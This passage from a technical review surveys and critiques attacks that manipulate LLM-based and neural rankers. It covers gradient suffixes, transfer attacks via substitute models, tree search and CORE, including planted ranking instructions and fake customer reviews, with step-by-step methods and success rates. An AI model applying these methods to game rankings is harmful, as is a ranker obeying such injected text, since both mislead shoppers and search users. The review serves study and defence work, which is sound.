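The weight also causes one of RAF's typical failures. When the model is confident about each next word, readability can dominate throughout, and RAF then continues the description fluently without promoting the product. For one camera, Xing and colleagues got a smooth list of possible uses that had no effect on the ranking.

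### Testing the three methods on shuffled lists

Xing and colleagues compared RAF with STS and StealthRank on the same four models and three product categories that Tang and colleagues used. They shuffled the list for every run and averaged ten runs per product. The table gives the average ranks (1 is best) on Llama-3.1-8B, alongside the earlier results from the StealthRank study.

| Method and test | Books | Cameras | Coffee machines |
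|---|---|---|---|
| STS, StealthRank study | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| STS, RAF study | 6.70 | 6.83 | 5.85 |
| StealthRank, own study, target last | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| StealthRank, own study, target placed at random | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| StealthRank, RAF study | 6.68 | 5.20 | 7.34 |
| RAF, own study | 4.43 | 3.37 | 3.26 |

Xing and colleagues expect an average rank of 5.5 without any attack. If every product takes a turn as the target and the ranker names all ten, the average must be (1 + 2 + … + 10) / 10 = 5.5, whatever the ranker prefers. Compared with 5.5, STS made the target's average rank slightly worse in all three categories, and StealthRank improved it only for cameras. With STS, the average rank was also worse than 5.5 on the other three models in every category.

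However, the 5.5 was calculated, not measured, and it's too low if the ranker leaves products out. One of the published examples gives a rank of 11 in a list of ten, so missing products evidently count as eleventh. If the ranker named only eight products, the average rank without an attack would be 5.8, and if it named six, 6.5. STS averaged 6.46 over the three categories, so its suffixes may have had no effect rather than made the ranks worse.

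The closest thing to a measured baseline is a version of RAF that optimised only for readability. Its suffixes gave an average rank of 5.81 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3.69 for the full method. Both versions add text to the description, so the gain of 2.1 places comes from optimising for rank. Even with the weights, the prompt and hundreds of exact tests per token, the full method was far from reliably reaching first place.

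### What the fixed position had hidden

Xing and colleagues shuffled the lists because, they write, the earlier studies always placed the target last. A fixed position can make an attack look more effective than it is in two ways. First, some models favour late items, as Bito and colleagues found for Llama-3.2-3B, so a target in last place may have an advantage even without a suffix. Second, the search may find tokens that work only in that position. In a prompt like the one Kumar and Lakkaraju used, the shopper's request follows the product list, so a suffix on the last product would always come right before the request. If the product were higher in the list, a rival's description would follow the suffix instead.

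But the fixed position can't explain most of the drop in the table. Tang and colleagues had tested StealthRank with the target placed at random, which worsened its rank on Llama-3.1-8B by at most 0.6 places, while Xing and colleagues measured ranks four to six places worse. Xing and colleagues' description of the STS study doesn't match that study either, because Kumar and Lakkaraju put the target third in their sample prompt and also tested shuffled lists.

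Part of the gap may come from how the researchers chose which suffix to report. Tang and colleagues work on five suffixes at a time and, after each round, select the one that gives the target its best rank. If all five suffixes simply moved the target to a random place among the ten, their average rank would be 5.5, but the best of the five would average 2.2. So if the researchers scored the selected suffix on the same list they had used to select it, some of its apparent success would be luck. In one run, a book went from seventh to first to ninth, which suggests that there was plenty of variation to select from.

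Nimase and colleagues found that changing the evaluation script alone can change a method's measured gain five-fold. They also found that the released code for StealthRank and RAF formats prompts for Llama-3.1 in Llama-2's chat format. If the published experiments used this code, their results for Llama-3.1-8B come from a ranker given wrongly formatted prompts, which no competent operator would use. In the benchmark, the suffixes were also weak under a ranking prompt that the search had not used.

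The comparison is therefore good evidence that average ranks near 1 don't hold up when the test procedure changes, but it doesn't show why. Rivalry between research groups is an unlikely explanation, since the StealthRank and RAF papers have the same last author, Xiyang Hu. RAF's advantage still calls for some caution, because Xing and colleagues designed the test and tuned all the methods themselves.

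### Readable text made the search easier

When Xing and colleagues removed RAF's readability requirement, its average rank on Llama-3.1-8B worsened from 3.69 to 5.01, even though the requirement rules out most of the possible suffixes. A complete search could not do worse without the requirement, because every readable suffix would still be available, so RAF's search must have missed better suffixes. Xing and colleagues report that without the readability term, the shortlist changed drastically from one step to the next, so the search had difficulty settling on a token and took several times as long.

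This supports the argument that an attacker does better by searching among fluent texts than among arbitrary tokens. The texts RAF found are often ordinary. For two different coffee machines, the search arrived at nearly the same generic praise for materials and ease of use. For a book, it produced a claim that the book had won a major literary prize, and the ranker put the book first. The method does not check whether such claims are true.

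A copywriter or a language model could have come up with all this without a gradient. None of the three studies compared its optimised suffixes with a persuasive sentence written in a single attempt, so they can't show how much of the effect required access to the weights. RAF's readability-only version can't serve as that comparison, because its text only continues the description and doesn't promote the product.

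## Experiments that optimise on a substitute model

An attacker who lacks the ranker's weights can run the search on a substitute model they control (many papers call it a surrogate), then publish the resulting text in the hope that the real ranker responds the same way. Transfer is the extent to which a text made on the substitute works on other rankers. The search takes as many steps as before, but the attacker runs them on their own computer, where the ranker's operator can't see or limit them.

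A text that works on the substitute can fail on the real system because of any of three changes:

- Another model. The search may have found tokens that exploit a quirk of the substitute's weights.
- Another prompt. The search lowered the loss for one set of instructions and one list format, and the operator uses others.
- Other competitors. In a listwise prompt, the effect of the text can depend on the rival descriptions around it, and the retriever may select different rivals for the next shopper.

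Cross-encoders and dense retrievers score each text separately and without a ranking prompt, so only the model changes when an attack is transferred from a substitute to one of them. Most published transfer results are for these kinds of rankers.

### Imitating a ranker from its outputs

Two attacks from 2022 built a substitute by copying the target, a ranker based on BERT, a language model much smaller than today's. In *PRADA* (2022), the attacker sends the target a collection of queries and treats the top k results for each as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. The attacker then trains another BERT model to score the relevant results above the irrelevant ones by a fixed margin. In *Order-Disorder*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) get more training pairs from each ranked list by pairing every result with every other and treating the higher-ranked one as better. A list of ten results gives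 45 such pairs, compared with 21 when k is 3 and the pairs are only between the top 3 and the other 7.

Imitating the ranker uses queries more efficiently than a search that uses only the target item's rank. The full order of ten items carries up to log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits, compared with log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits for one item's rank. The attacker also makes the queries only once and can then use the imitation for any number of texts.

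Training a good imitation of a ranker still takes many queries. In *EMPRA*, Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) trained imitations of a cross-encoder called MiniLM on its answers to 6,837 queries and to 200. They measured each ranker by MRR@10, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result and counts zero if none is in the top ten. On a scale of 0 to 100, MiniLM scored 39.5, the imitation trained on 6,837 queries scored 37.0, and the one trained on 200 scored 23.0. A ranker trained on other public data, without querying MiniLM, scored 21.0, so the 200 queries helped very little, at least by this measure.

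Two rankers can reach the same quality score with different lists. Liu and colleagues also measured agreement, and found that their imitation shared 77.2% of its top ten results with the original. But they measured this on ordinary passages, and an attack depends on whether the two models agree about passages altered to fool one of them.

In one experiment, a few tokens optimised on an imitation of the ranker were added to the front of passages that the original ranked between 995th and 1,000th. Nearly 98% of the passages rose, but this means little because passages ranked that low could hardly fall. Nearly 40% reached the top 100, a strong result for an attack without the ranker's weights.

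A later test found a far weaker effect. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) ran the released code for both 2022 attacks against MiniLM. *Order-Disorder* raised passages from positions 996 to 1,000 by an average of 80 places. If 40% of them had reached the top 100, the average gain would have been above 350. Fewer than half of the passages that started between 51st and 100th rose. *PRADA*, which replaces words with near-synonyms, moved 1.2% of the passages in that 51st-to-100th group into the top ten.

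### EMPRA: moving a sentence towards the query

EMPRA changes a sentence's embedding and then turns the result back into words. For each sentence of the target document, the method computes an embedding E and moves it towards an anchor A. The anchor can be the query, the document that currently ranks first, or the most similar sentence in that document. Each step is

E ← E + η · clip(gradient of cos(E, A), −ε, ε)

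where η is the step size, cos(E, A) measures the similarity of the two embeddings, and the clipping keeps the sentence from drifting too far from its original meaning. A separate model, trained to reconstruct text from embeddings, writes a sentence whose embedding is close to the new E. The attacker therefore ends up with real text, which optimising token embeddings directly would not give.

EMPRA then tries every new sentence at every position in the document. A passage of four sentences with three anchors gives 12 new sentences and five places to put them, or 60 candidate documents. The method selects the one with the best mix of coherence and relevance to the query, using a ranker other than the victim (the ranker under attack) to score relevance. Bigdeli and colleagues call the attack "surrogate-agnostic" because this ranker need not imitate the victim. This report still counts it as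 a substitute because the attacker optimises against it instead of the victim, although only by choosing among finished candidates. The attacker also has to know the query and look up which document ranks first for it.

Against MiniLM, Bigdeli and colleagues moved almost 96% of documents from positions 51–100 into the top ten, and 65% of those from positions 996–1,000. *Led to Mislead* repeated the attack on the same ranker and passage collection and reported 43.5% and 10.7%. The two papers share a first author, so unfamiliarity with the method can't explain the difference.

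The choice of test queries probably explains part of the gap. The later study began with 1,000 queries and set aside 125 for which its own data-generation method had produced no strong result on any document. All 125 went into the 200-query test set, so difficult queries made up 62.5% of the test but only 12.5% of the original sample. On the 2019 queries of the TREC Deep Learning benchmark, which were not selected this way, EMPRA reached 78.7% and 44.2%. These results are closer to the original claim but still well below it.

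### CRAFT: training a model to write the sentence

CRAFT, the method that *Led to Mislead* introduces, moves the search into the training of a language model. The training has three stages:

1. A language model reads a query, a target document and the five top-ranked documents, and writes candidate sentences to insert. MiniLM ranks the altered documents. If none reaches the top ten, the model revises the best candidates, for up to five rounds.
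2. The researchers fine-tune a second language model to reproduce the sentences that worked.
3. This model writes several sentences for each document. The researchers pair the best one that reached the top ten, s⁺, with the best one that didn't, s⁻, and train the model to prefer the former.

The third stage minimises

−log σ(β · [log p(s⁺) − log p(s⁻)])

where p is the probability that the model assigns to a sentence, β sets how sharply it should prefer one to the other, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as s⁺ becomes more probable relative to s⁻. Both sentences in a pair are strong, so the model has to learn what separates a success from a near miss.

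The inserted sentence must use terms related to the query and the top-ranked documents, though it may not answer the query directly. It adds about 20 tokens and leaves the original text unchanged.

Bigdeli and colleagues write that the finished model needs no further access to the victim. Their inference algorithm contradicts this, because it scores every candidate with a ranker and keeps the best. The MiniLM results therefore involve query access. The other four rankers in the table provide evidence on transfer if MiniLM also selected the candidates there, which the algorithm doesn't specify. The figures show the share of documents that ended up in the top ten with the stronger of the two CRAFT models. Starting positions refer to MiniLM's ranking.

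| Ranker | Type | From 51–100 | From 996–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | cross-encoder | 44.5% | 22.2% |
| DistilRoBERTa | cross-encoder | 43.1% | 23.5% |
| ELECTRA | cross-encoder | 43.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | dense retriever | 27.6% | 4.6% |
| RankZephyr | listwise language model | 19.0% | 5.6% |

The sentences worked almost as well on the other two cross-encoders as on MiniLM, but this is a weak test of transfer because all three models were trained to rank on the same public dataset, MS MARCO. The success rate fell by more than half on RankZephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model that ranks passages 20 at a time from a prompt. The remaining successes still show that text optimised on a small cross-encoder can move a passage in a generative ranker, under a prompt that the search never used. Very few of these passages can have been in RankZephyr's top ten already, because only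 0.3% of the first group were there after *PRADA*'s ineffective edits.

How well an attack transferred to RankZephyr depended greatly on the kind of text it added. Brittle-BERT, a gradient attack that puts a short string of tokens at the front of a document, moved 12.9% of the first group into MiniLM's top ten. Its success rate was 16.1% on DistilRoBERTa and 18.1% on ELECTRA, but only 0.6% on RankZephyr. EMPRA, which inserts whole sentences, dropped from 43.5% to 13.5% on RankZephyr. A plausible reason is that any competent ranker treats a sentence about the query's topic as a sign of relevance, whereas a token string may work only on models that learned the same shortcuts. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fluency.

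### Hiding a document from an unknown retriever

The attacks described so far all assume that the attacker knows the query. *Someone Hid It!* (Li and colleagues, ICML 2026) drops that assumption. In its "complete black-box" setting, the attacker sees only the document and adds ten tokens to its end. These tokens are meant to stop a dense retriever from finding the document, so the attack targets the stage before the ranker and demotes the document rather than promoting it.

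Since the attacker doesn't know the query, the method tries to move the document away from everything a user might ask on its topic. With d′ for the altered document, g for the substitute's embedding function and T for the set of texts on the topic, the objective is

minimise over d′: the maximum over X in T of sim(g(d′), g(X))

The objective uses the maximum because the real query q is somewhere in T, so its similarity to the document can't exceed that of the closest text in T. Lowering the maximum therefore limits the similarity of every text in T, including q. Suppose a document's similarities to three possible queries are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.1 leaves the maximum at 0.7, so the attacker has to lower the 0.7 to improve the objective.

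Nobody can list every text on a topic, so the method works with samples:

1. A language model reads the document and writes several queries that it might answer.
2. A GCG search changes the ten added tokens to reduce the document's similarity to the closest query.
3. Another GCG search changes the queries to bring them closer to the altered document again.
4. The two searches alternate, for 20 rounds in the experiments.

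The attacker uses the altered queries only on their own computer, to find weak spots in the edit that the original samples would have missed. Ten queries worked better than five on every retriever and dataset tested, but 15 sometimes weakened the attack. The search took an average of 23 seconds per document.

### A shortcut in the search

The default version of the attack replaces the substitute's final embeddings with the vectors from its lookup table, before any layer of the model has processed them. It measures the similarity of a document and a query by averaging over all pairs of their tokens:

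sim = (1 / (L · L′)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

Here xᵢ and x′ⱼ are the vectors of the document's and the query's tokens, and L and L′ are the lengths of the two texts. Li and colleagues found that optimising this distance transferred better than optimising the distance between the final embeddings. They suggest that a distance optimised at the last layer has less influence once it is projected back to the input text than one optimised at the first layer, because the model has so many parameters.

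The formula also removes most of the difficulty of a token search. Each added token contributes its own average similarity to the query's tokens, regardless of the other nine. For one fixed query, the attacker could therefore check each token in the vocabulary once and add the best one ten times. The tokens depend on one another only through the maximum over several queries. This version of the problem may not need the study's long gradient search.

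The shortcut also accounts for most of the effect on Qwen1.5-7B, the retriever that suffered most. Before the attack, its recall@50 (the share of relevant documents that appear in the top 50 results) averaged 0.442 over four datasets. It stayed at 0.442 when the search used final embeddings and a fixed set of sampled queries, and fell to 0.434 when the queries could adapt. With the shortcut's lookup-table vectors, it fell to 0.375. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' claim that most of the attack's effectiveness comes from the adapting queries. All the differences were small on the other two retrievers in this comparison.

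### Results for seven retrievers

All the experiments used Qwen1.5-4B as the substitute model. The datasets cover economics, psychology, biology and robotics. Each has about 100 queries and 50,000 to 62,000 documents, and the researchers altered every relevant document. For comparison, they gave a language model the real query and asked it to write tokens that would lower the document's rank.

| Retriever | Recall@50 before | After the attack | After tokens from a prompted model |
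|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 0.442 | 0.375 | 0.494 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.396 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
| Jina-Embeddings-v3 | 0.434 | 0.408 | 0.457 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.428 | 0.405 | 0.462 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 0.419 | 0.399 | 0.459 |
| Granite-Embedding-R2 | 0.334 | 0.323 | 0.356 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.333 | 0.329 | 0.362 |

The attack lowered recall on all seven models, though the drop was negligible on one. Recall fell most, by about 15% of its original value, on a model from the same family as the substitute. It fell by about 11% on E5-Mistral and by 6% or less on the others. Li and colleagues suspect that the developers of Qwen3-Embedding trained it to resist injected text, but they have no direct evidence.

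Knowing the query gave an attacker little advantage. A plain GCG search on the same substitute, using the real query, brought Qwen1.5-7B down only to 0.424. On EmbeddingGemma it reached 0.402, almost the same as the new attack. *PRADA* had the real queries, access to the victim and a tenth of the data for training its imitation model, but still left Qwen1.5-7B at 0.425.

The last column matters more to a seller. The prompted model was supposed to make documents harder to find, but its tokens made them easier to find on every retriever. On four of the seven, this accidental promotion was larger than the deliberate demotion. Li and colleagues think that a language model tends to write related words even when told not to. The model had seen the query, so the result doesn't show what a writer could do without seeing it, but it suggests that raising a document's similarity to a query is much easier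 than lowering it.

They also reversed their attack to promote an unrelated document in the economics data, which raised Recall@50 from 0.2% to 0.6%. The method works by moving a text out of its topic, so they expect it to be of little use for a document that is already relevant and only needs a higher rank, which is a seller's usual position.

### The transfer theorem, premise by premise

Li and colleagues support the attack with a theorem about when an edit made on the substitute g will work on the victim f. It relies on a property they call precision. A retriever is precise on a topic T, with gap ε and share p, if for at least a share p of the texts outside T, any two texts in T are more similar to each other than any text in T is to the outside text, by at least ε. The argument then runs as follows:

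1. The victim f is precise on T, which contains the original document and the user's query q.
2. The search succeeds on the substitute. For some positive gap, the similarity between g(d′) and any text in T is lower, by at least that gap, than the lowest similarity between two texts in T.
3. Therefore d′ lies outside T.
4. Therefore, with probability p, sim(f(d′), f(q)) is at least ε below the lowest similarity that f gives to two texts in T.

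The printed theorem has g instead of f on the right-hand side of the last line, and the proof has a maximum where the definition gives a minimum. The version above is consistent with the definition.

The third line follows from the second, because if d′ belonged to T, its similarity to another text in T couldn't be lower than the minimum similarity between texts in T. The problem is what counts as belonging to T. If membership depends on subject matter, a long biology article with ten stray tokens at the end is still about biology and stays in T. The second premise can then be true only of the queries that the attacker sampled, not of the whole topic.

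If the substitute's embeddings define the topic instead, so that T is whatever g groups together, then d′ is outside T, but the first premise becomes much stronger. It now requires the victim's topic boundary to match the substitute's, even for texts that a search has pushed across the substitute's boundary. A transfer theorem should establish whether two models agree on such texts, but here their agreement is assumed.

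The probability in the last line has a similar problem. The share p is calculated over texts outside the topic. If f separates 950 of 1,000 such texts from the topic, one drawn at random has a 95% chance of being among the 950. But d′ is an article on the topic with a few tokens added, not a random draw, so it may well resemble the 50 exceptions. The theorem also assumes that f and g are independent. Taken literally, this would mean that a search on g gives no information about f, whereas transfer requires the two models to have something in common.

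Li and colleagues tested precision on 240 texts that a language model had written on 24 topics. The texts on many topics formed tight groups. For Qwen1.5-7B and chemical engineering, 99.6% of outside texts were separated by a gap of 0.1. For Chinese politics, the share was 1.3% even with no gap. The test used only ordinary texts, so it doesn't cover the altered documents that the argument depends on.

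A further check did use altered documents. When an edit had worked on the substitute, it also lowered the victim's similarity between document and query in 59% to 80% of cases, depending on the dataset, but by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 8%. The check includes no comparison with ten random tokens, which might also lower the similarity more often than not. A fall of less than 0.05 is also small for a document that has supposedly left its topic, since similarities between texts on chemical engineering ranged from 0.67 to 0.90 for Qwen1.5-7B. The results fit a simpler explanation, in which the tokens shift most documents slightly and some that were near the cut-off drop out of the top 50.

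### Transfer between prompts and sets of competitors

The evidence for gradient attacks on generative rankers has the opposite gap. In the results described earlier for STS, StealthRank and RAF, each suffix was tested on the model and prompt for which it was optimised, with only the order of the products changed. Reordering products is a weaker change than introducing new competitors, because every rival description was already in the prompt during the search. Even so, STS suffixes optimised with a fixed product order lost much of their benefit when the products were shuffled.

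The table shows what changed between optimisation and testing in the experiments described so far.

| Method | Model | Ranking prompt | Competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order-Disorder | imitation to original | none | no effect on the score |
| EMPRA | separate ranker to victim | none | no effect on the score |
| CRAFT, on cross-encoders and the retriever | MiniLM to others | none | no effect on the score |
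| CRAFT, on RankZephyr | MiniLM to RankZephyr | new | present in the prompt for the first time |
| Someone Hid It! | Qwen1.5-4B to seven retrievers | none | unknown, but no effect on the score |
| STS, StealthRank, RAF | same | same | same products, new order |

A seller attacking a shop's ranker faces all three changes at once. Of these experiments, only CRAFT's test on RankZephyr comes close to that situation. Its texts were fluent sentences written for a known query, with access to the top-ranked documents, so the test doesn't show whether a suffix of optimised tokens would still work after the same transfer. Brittle-BERT's near-total failure on RankZephyr is a bad sign for such suffixes, though its tokens came from a search on a small encoder rather than on another generative model. The benchmark by Nimase and colleagues showed that a new prompt alone can weaken such suffixes.

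## Experiments that only query the ranker

An attacker who doubts that a substitute resembles the real ranker can test texts on the real one instead. The attacker must then improve the text using only the rankings that the ranker returns.

### What replaces the gradient

The order the ranker returns can replace the exact loss in GCG, but not the gradient, which GCG uses to shortlist changes to test. The attacks in this section use a language model to produce the shortlist instead. The model reads earlier attempts and their results and writes new texts, so the search covers only texts that a fluent writer might think of. An attacker can also ask the attacked model itself for comparisons. *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a search, though not for ranking, guided by asking a model which of two inputs came closer to the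 attacker's goal.

### Tree search, step by step

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, developed the tree search to find prompts that make safety-trained models answer harmful requests. Pfrommer and colleagues adapted it to ranking. Their version works as follows:

1. A language model, the writer, reads the product page and proposes several texts to add to it.
2. The ranker answers the shopper's request with each text in place, using a newly shuffled list each time. A text's score is the target's average score over these answers, on the scale from 8 (first) to 0 (missing).
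3. If a text scores above a set threshold, the search stops and returns it.
4. Otherwise the attacker keeps only the best texts.
5. The writer revises each of them several times. It sees the earlier versions, the ranker's answers and the scores, and has to state what to improve before it writes.
6. The search returns to the scoring step, up to a maximum number of rounds.

The writer sees slightly more than the returned order, because a conversational engine's answer also describes the products in prose.

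Pfrommer and colleagues started with three texts and allowed up to five rounds of revision. In each round, they wrote three revisions of each text and kept the best five texts. The first round produces 9 revisions and each later round up to 15, so a full search covers up to 3 + 9 + 4 × 15 = 72 texts, including the starting three. They scored each text on two answers, which takes up to 144 queries.

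The original method also had a second language model discard unsuitable prompts before they reached the target. Pfrommer and colleagues left this filter out because a product's rank can be measured precisely without a judge. Without the filter, the original search needed an average of 55 queries on GPT-4 Turbo instead of 23. Branching mattered more for the success rate, which fell from 84% to 48% when the writer produced only one revision at a time, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the search 40 times to compensate.

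They also compared tree search with published results for GCG. On Vicuna-13B, both methods succeeded for 98% of the harmful requests, but tree search needed an average of 12 queries and GCG needed 256,000 tests. On Llama-2-7B, GCG succeeded for 54% and tree search for only 4%. A language model can therefore replace the gradient when attacking some models, but for others it may never propose the texts that work.

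### A small tree

Suppose a list has eight products and the target usually comes seventh. The writer proposes four texts. After each round, the attacker keeps the best two and has the writer revise each twice. As in the experiments, the attacker tests each text in two shuffled lists and stops searching when an average score exceeds 7. The ranks in this example are invented.

| Round | Text | Ranks in the two lists | Average score | Result |
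|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 7, 6 | 2.5 | dropped |
| 1 | B | 5, 3 | 5.0 | kept |
| 1 | C | 8, 7 | 1.5 | dropped |
| 1 | D | 6, 5 | 3.5 | kept |
| 2 | B1 | 4, 4 | 5.0 | dropped |
| 2 | B2 | 2, 3 | 6.5 | kept |
| 2 | D1 | 3, 1 | 7.0 | kept |
| 2 | D2 | 7, 5 | 3.0 | dropped |
| 3 | D1a | 2, 2 | 7.0 | not above 7 |
| 3 | D1b | 1, 2 | 7.5 | search stops |

The search tested ten texts and used 20 queries. It never tested the two revisions of B2, which would have taken four more.

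The winning text, D1b, descends from D, which was clearly worse than B in the first round. An attacker who kept only the best text would have dropped D and never reached D1b. But D1b beat D1a by just one place in one list, so the next shuffle could easily reverse their order.

### The effects of name, page text and position

Before attacking the rankers, Pfrommer and colleagues measured what normally influences their rankings. They collected 1,147 pages from manufacturers' websites, in 50 product categories from shampoo to lawn mowers. The experiments used eight brands per category, with one page per brand.

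They then separated the effects of the product's name, its page text and its position in the prompt by mixing names and pages. In each category, they ranked 80 random combinations and calculated an F-statistic for each factor. The F-statistic is the variation in scores between groups divided by the variation within them. A value near 1 means the factor makes no difference, and larger values mean a stronger effect.

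GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended heavily on the product name and hardly at all on the page. The name also mattered a lot overall for Llama 3 70B, but the balance between name and page differed sharply across categories. Mixtral 8x22B was very sensitive to position, with a median F-statistic of about 127. All the models favoured products listed early in the prompt.

Brand name and page content can interact. Among tablets, GPT-4 Turbo ranked the page for a model by the little-known brand CHUWI poorly under almost any brand name. It ranked Samsung's tablet highly with every page except CHUWI's.

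### How far tree search moved the worst product

The attack targeted the lowest-ranked product in each of the 50 categories and added the text at the start of its page. The table shows the average gain in score, and that gain as a share of the distance to first place. One point is usually one place. A product that rises from an average score of 2 to 7 gains 5 points out of a possible 6, or 83%.

| Ranker | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
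|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |

Ordinary page text had little effect on GPT-4 Turbo's rankings, yet the attack achieved most of the possible gain. A ranker can therefore be vulnerable even when normal product copy barely affects it. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them respond to apparent instructions anywhere in the prompt. The successful texts they published fit this explanation, because they mix praise with instructions telling the ranker what to list first. The search may have partly rediscovered planted instructions, which an attacker could write without any search.

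Choosing the lowest-ranked product exaggerates the gains slightly, since some of these products ranked lowest by chance in the first measurement. If all eight products were equally good and each had ten runs, the lowest average would still be about one place below the middle. A one-place difference is too small to explain gains of three to six places. Results from an earlier generation of models may not hold for current ones, but these give no sign that greater capability protects a ranker, as GPT-4 Turbo was easier to manipulate than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

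The researchers also carried texts found on GPT-4 Turbo over to a commercial search model, with smaller gains.

### Higher-ranked documents as stepping stones

Tree search leaves the writer to work out why a text failed. *Attack-in-the-Chain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) gives it the documents that rank higher as models to imitate. The attacker knows the query and can read the ranked list of 100 documents. Each round works as follows:

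1. Draw 20 candidates from the documents above the target, with a probability proportional to 1/r² for a document at rank r. The first document is therefore 100 times as likely to be drawn as the tenth.
2. A language model reads the title and first three sentences of each candidate and picks five as anchors.
3. For each anchor, the language model works some of its key phrases into the target document.
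4. The attacker submits the five resulting versions to the ranker and keeps the one that climbs furthest.

Five rounds with five versions each take 25 queries. The number of words to change depends on the distance to the anchor:

words = 25 × (target's current rank − anchor's rank) / target's original rank

A document that starts at rank 98 can have about 20 words changed when the anchor is at rank 20. Once it has climbed to rank 30, an anchor at rank 10 allows only five changed words, so the edits get smaller as the document rises.

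Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three rankers that score each document separately. One of these, which they call RankLLM, is a smaller model trained to reproduce ChatGPT's rankings, not a generative ranker. The next table shows the share of documents that each attack moved into RankLLM's top ten. Term spamming replaces some of a document's words with words from the query. The spam column gives the share of altered documents that a spam detector caught at its most lenient setting.

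| Attack | Average queries | Top ten, from ranks 30–60 | Top ten, from the bottom five | Caught as spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term spamming | none | 79.4% | 19.7% | 39.2% |
| PRADA | 218 | 60.9% | 6.7% | 12.3% |
| Order-Disorder | 75 | 72.1% | 14.9% | 9.1% |
| Attack-in-the-Chain | 25 | 87.5% | 31.6% | 6.3% |

Attack-in-the-Chain used the fewest queries of the three query-based attacks and had the highest success rate. The other two use many of their queries to train a substitute, which Attack-in-the-Chain doesn't need. It did worse when it used the top five documents as anchors instead of letting the language model choose them, with 19.2% of the bottom documents reaching the top ten.

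Term spamming, which never queries the ranker, did slightly better than that simpler version. For documents in the middle of the list, feedback from the ranker added only eight percentage points to what repeating the query achieved. The search had a clearer advantage in hiding its changes, since human judges recognised most of the spammed documents as altered but accepted most of those from Attack-in-the-Chain.

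Some of the other results can't be correct as described. For a ranker based on BERT, Liu and colleagues report that documents from ranks 30 to 60 climbed 44.5 places on average. These documents started at about rank 45 on average, so they could have climbed at most about 44 places even if all of them had reached first place, and 5% didn't reach the top ten. The shares of documents reaching the top ten don't have this problem, but the average climbs may be unreliable.

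This kind of ranker is also easier to attack with few queries. It always gives the same document the same score, so each version needs only one query, and a rank out of 100 is more informative than a rank out of eight.

### CORE: three kinds of added content

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in Generative Engines for LLM-based Search*, tested newer commercial models. Their method, CORE, adds one of three kinds of content to a product's text. The researchers describe the whole method as black-box, but the three kinds need different access:

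| Content | What the attacker uses | Optimised on a substitute first? |
|---|---|---|
| String | sample rankings from the target, weights of a substitute | yes, for 2,000 steps |
| Reasoning | rankings returned by the target | no |
| Review | rankings returned by the target | no |

To find the string, Jin and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B as the substitute. They put examples of the target's rankings into its prompt rather than training it to imitate the target. They start with a string of 20 exclamation marks, change its embeddings by gradient search, and convert the result back into tokens. This is a transfer attack like those in the previous section.

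The attacker produces reasoning and review content by repeatedly querying the target ranker. A language model first drafts an argument for ranking the products in the order the attacker wants. The attacker adds the draft to the target item's text, submits the list and measures how similar the returned order is to the desired one. If the similarity is below 0.7, a language model revises the draft and the attacker tests it again, up to a maximum number of rounds. The reasoning version reads like a shopper comparing options. The review version presents the comparison as a past purchase, so it is in effect a fake customer review. In the main experiments, the same model served as ranker, writer and reviser.

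A similarity threshold for the whole list is a loose test of whether the target reached the top. If the measure were Kendall's tau, a list of ten items with the target in seventh place and the other nine in the desired order would score 1 − 2 × 6/45 = 0.73, which is high enough to end the loop.

### Results on ProductBench

Jin and colleagues built a benchmark, ProductBench, from 15 product categories with 200 products each. For every product, they collected the top ten results from Amazon's search and tried to promote the tenth. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

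With the best kind of content for each case, the target came first in 80.3% of trials on average and reached the top three in 86.6%. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded more to reasoning, while Gemini and Grok responded more to reviews. The string was much weaker. In five of the categories, it put the target first in 33% to 37% of trials on Gemini, Claude and Grok, compared with 81% to 85% for reviews. It was also easy to detect because its perplexity was 1,000 to 2,000, compared with about 30 for ordinary product text. Reviews had a perplexity close to that of ordinary text.

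These success rates are hard to interpret because the baseline is unclear. Jin and colleagues report that without an attack, the target never reached the top five, and explain that the models largely keep the order of the search results. But they also say that they use the original ranking as the baseline. If this means Amazon's order, the 0% is true by definition, because the last of ten products can't be in the top five. It would not measure how often the models promote the product without an attack.

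The target was also always last in the input so, as with the gradient attacks, it is unclear how well the added text would work elsewhere in the list. A control that replaced the optimised content with an ordinary sentence would help to settle both questions.

Jin and colleagues found CORE's reasoning and review content more effective than four earlier methods, including tree search. However, they ran the earlier methods on Llama-3.1-8B and transferred the finished texts to the commercial models, while CORE's loops received feedback directly from the commercial models. The result shows an advantage for feedback from the target model, which tree search can also use, but doesn't establish that CORE's loop is a better search method.

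### Iteration paid for in queries

These attacks show that a search can succeed without the ranker's weights. Apart from CORE's string, they need no gradients. But they still improve the text over repeated rounds, and each round uses queries to the target instead of computation on the attacker's own machine. Tree search takes up to 144 queries and Attack-in-the-Chain 25, far fewer than the hundreds of thousands of tests in GCG, mainly because a language model proposes better candidates than random token swaps do.

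The experiments don't establish that the repetition is necessary. The main results compare the product's rank before the attack with its rank after the search, so they don't separate the effect of the first draft from the effect of later revisions. If first drafts often work, much of the search only makes the attack more reliable.

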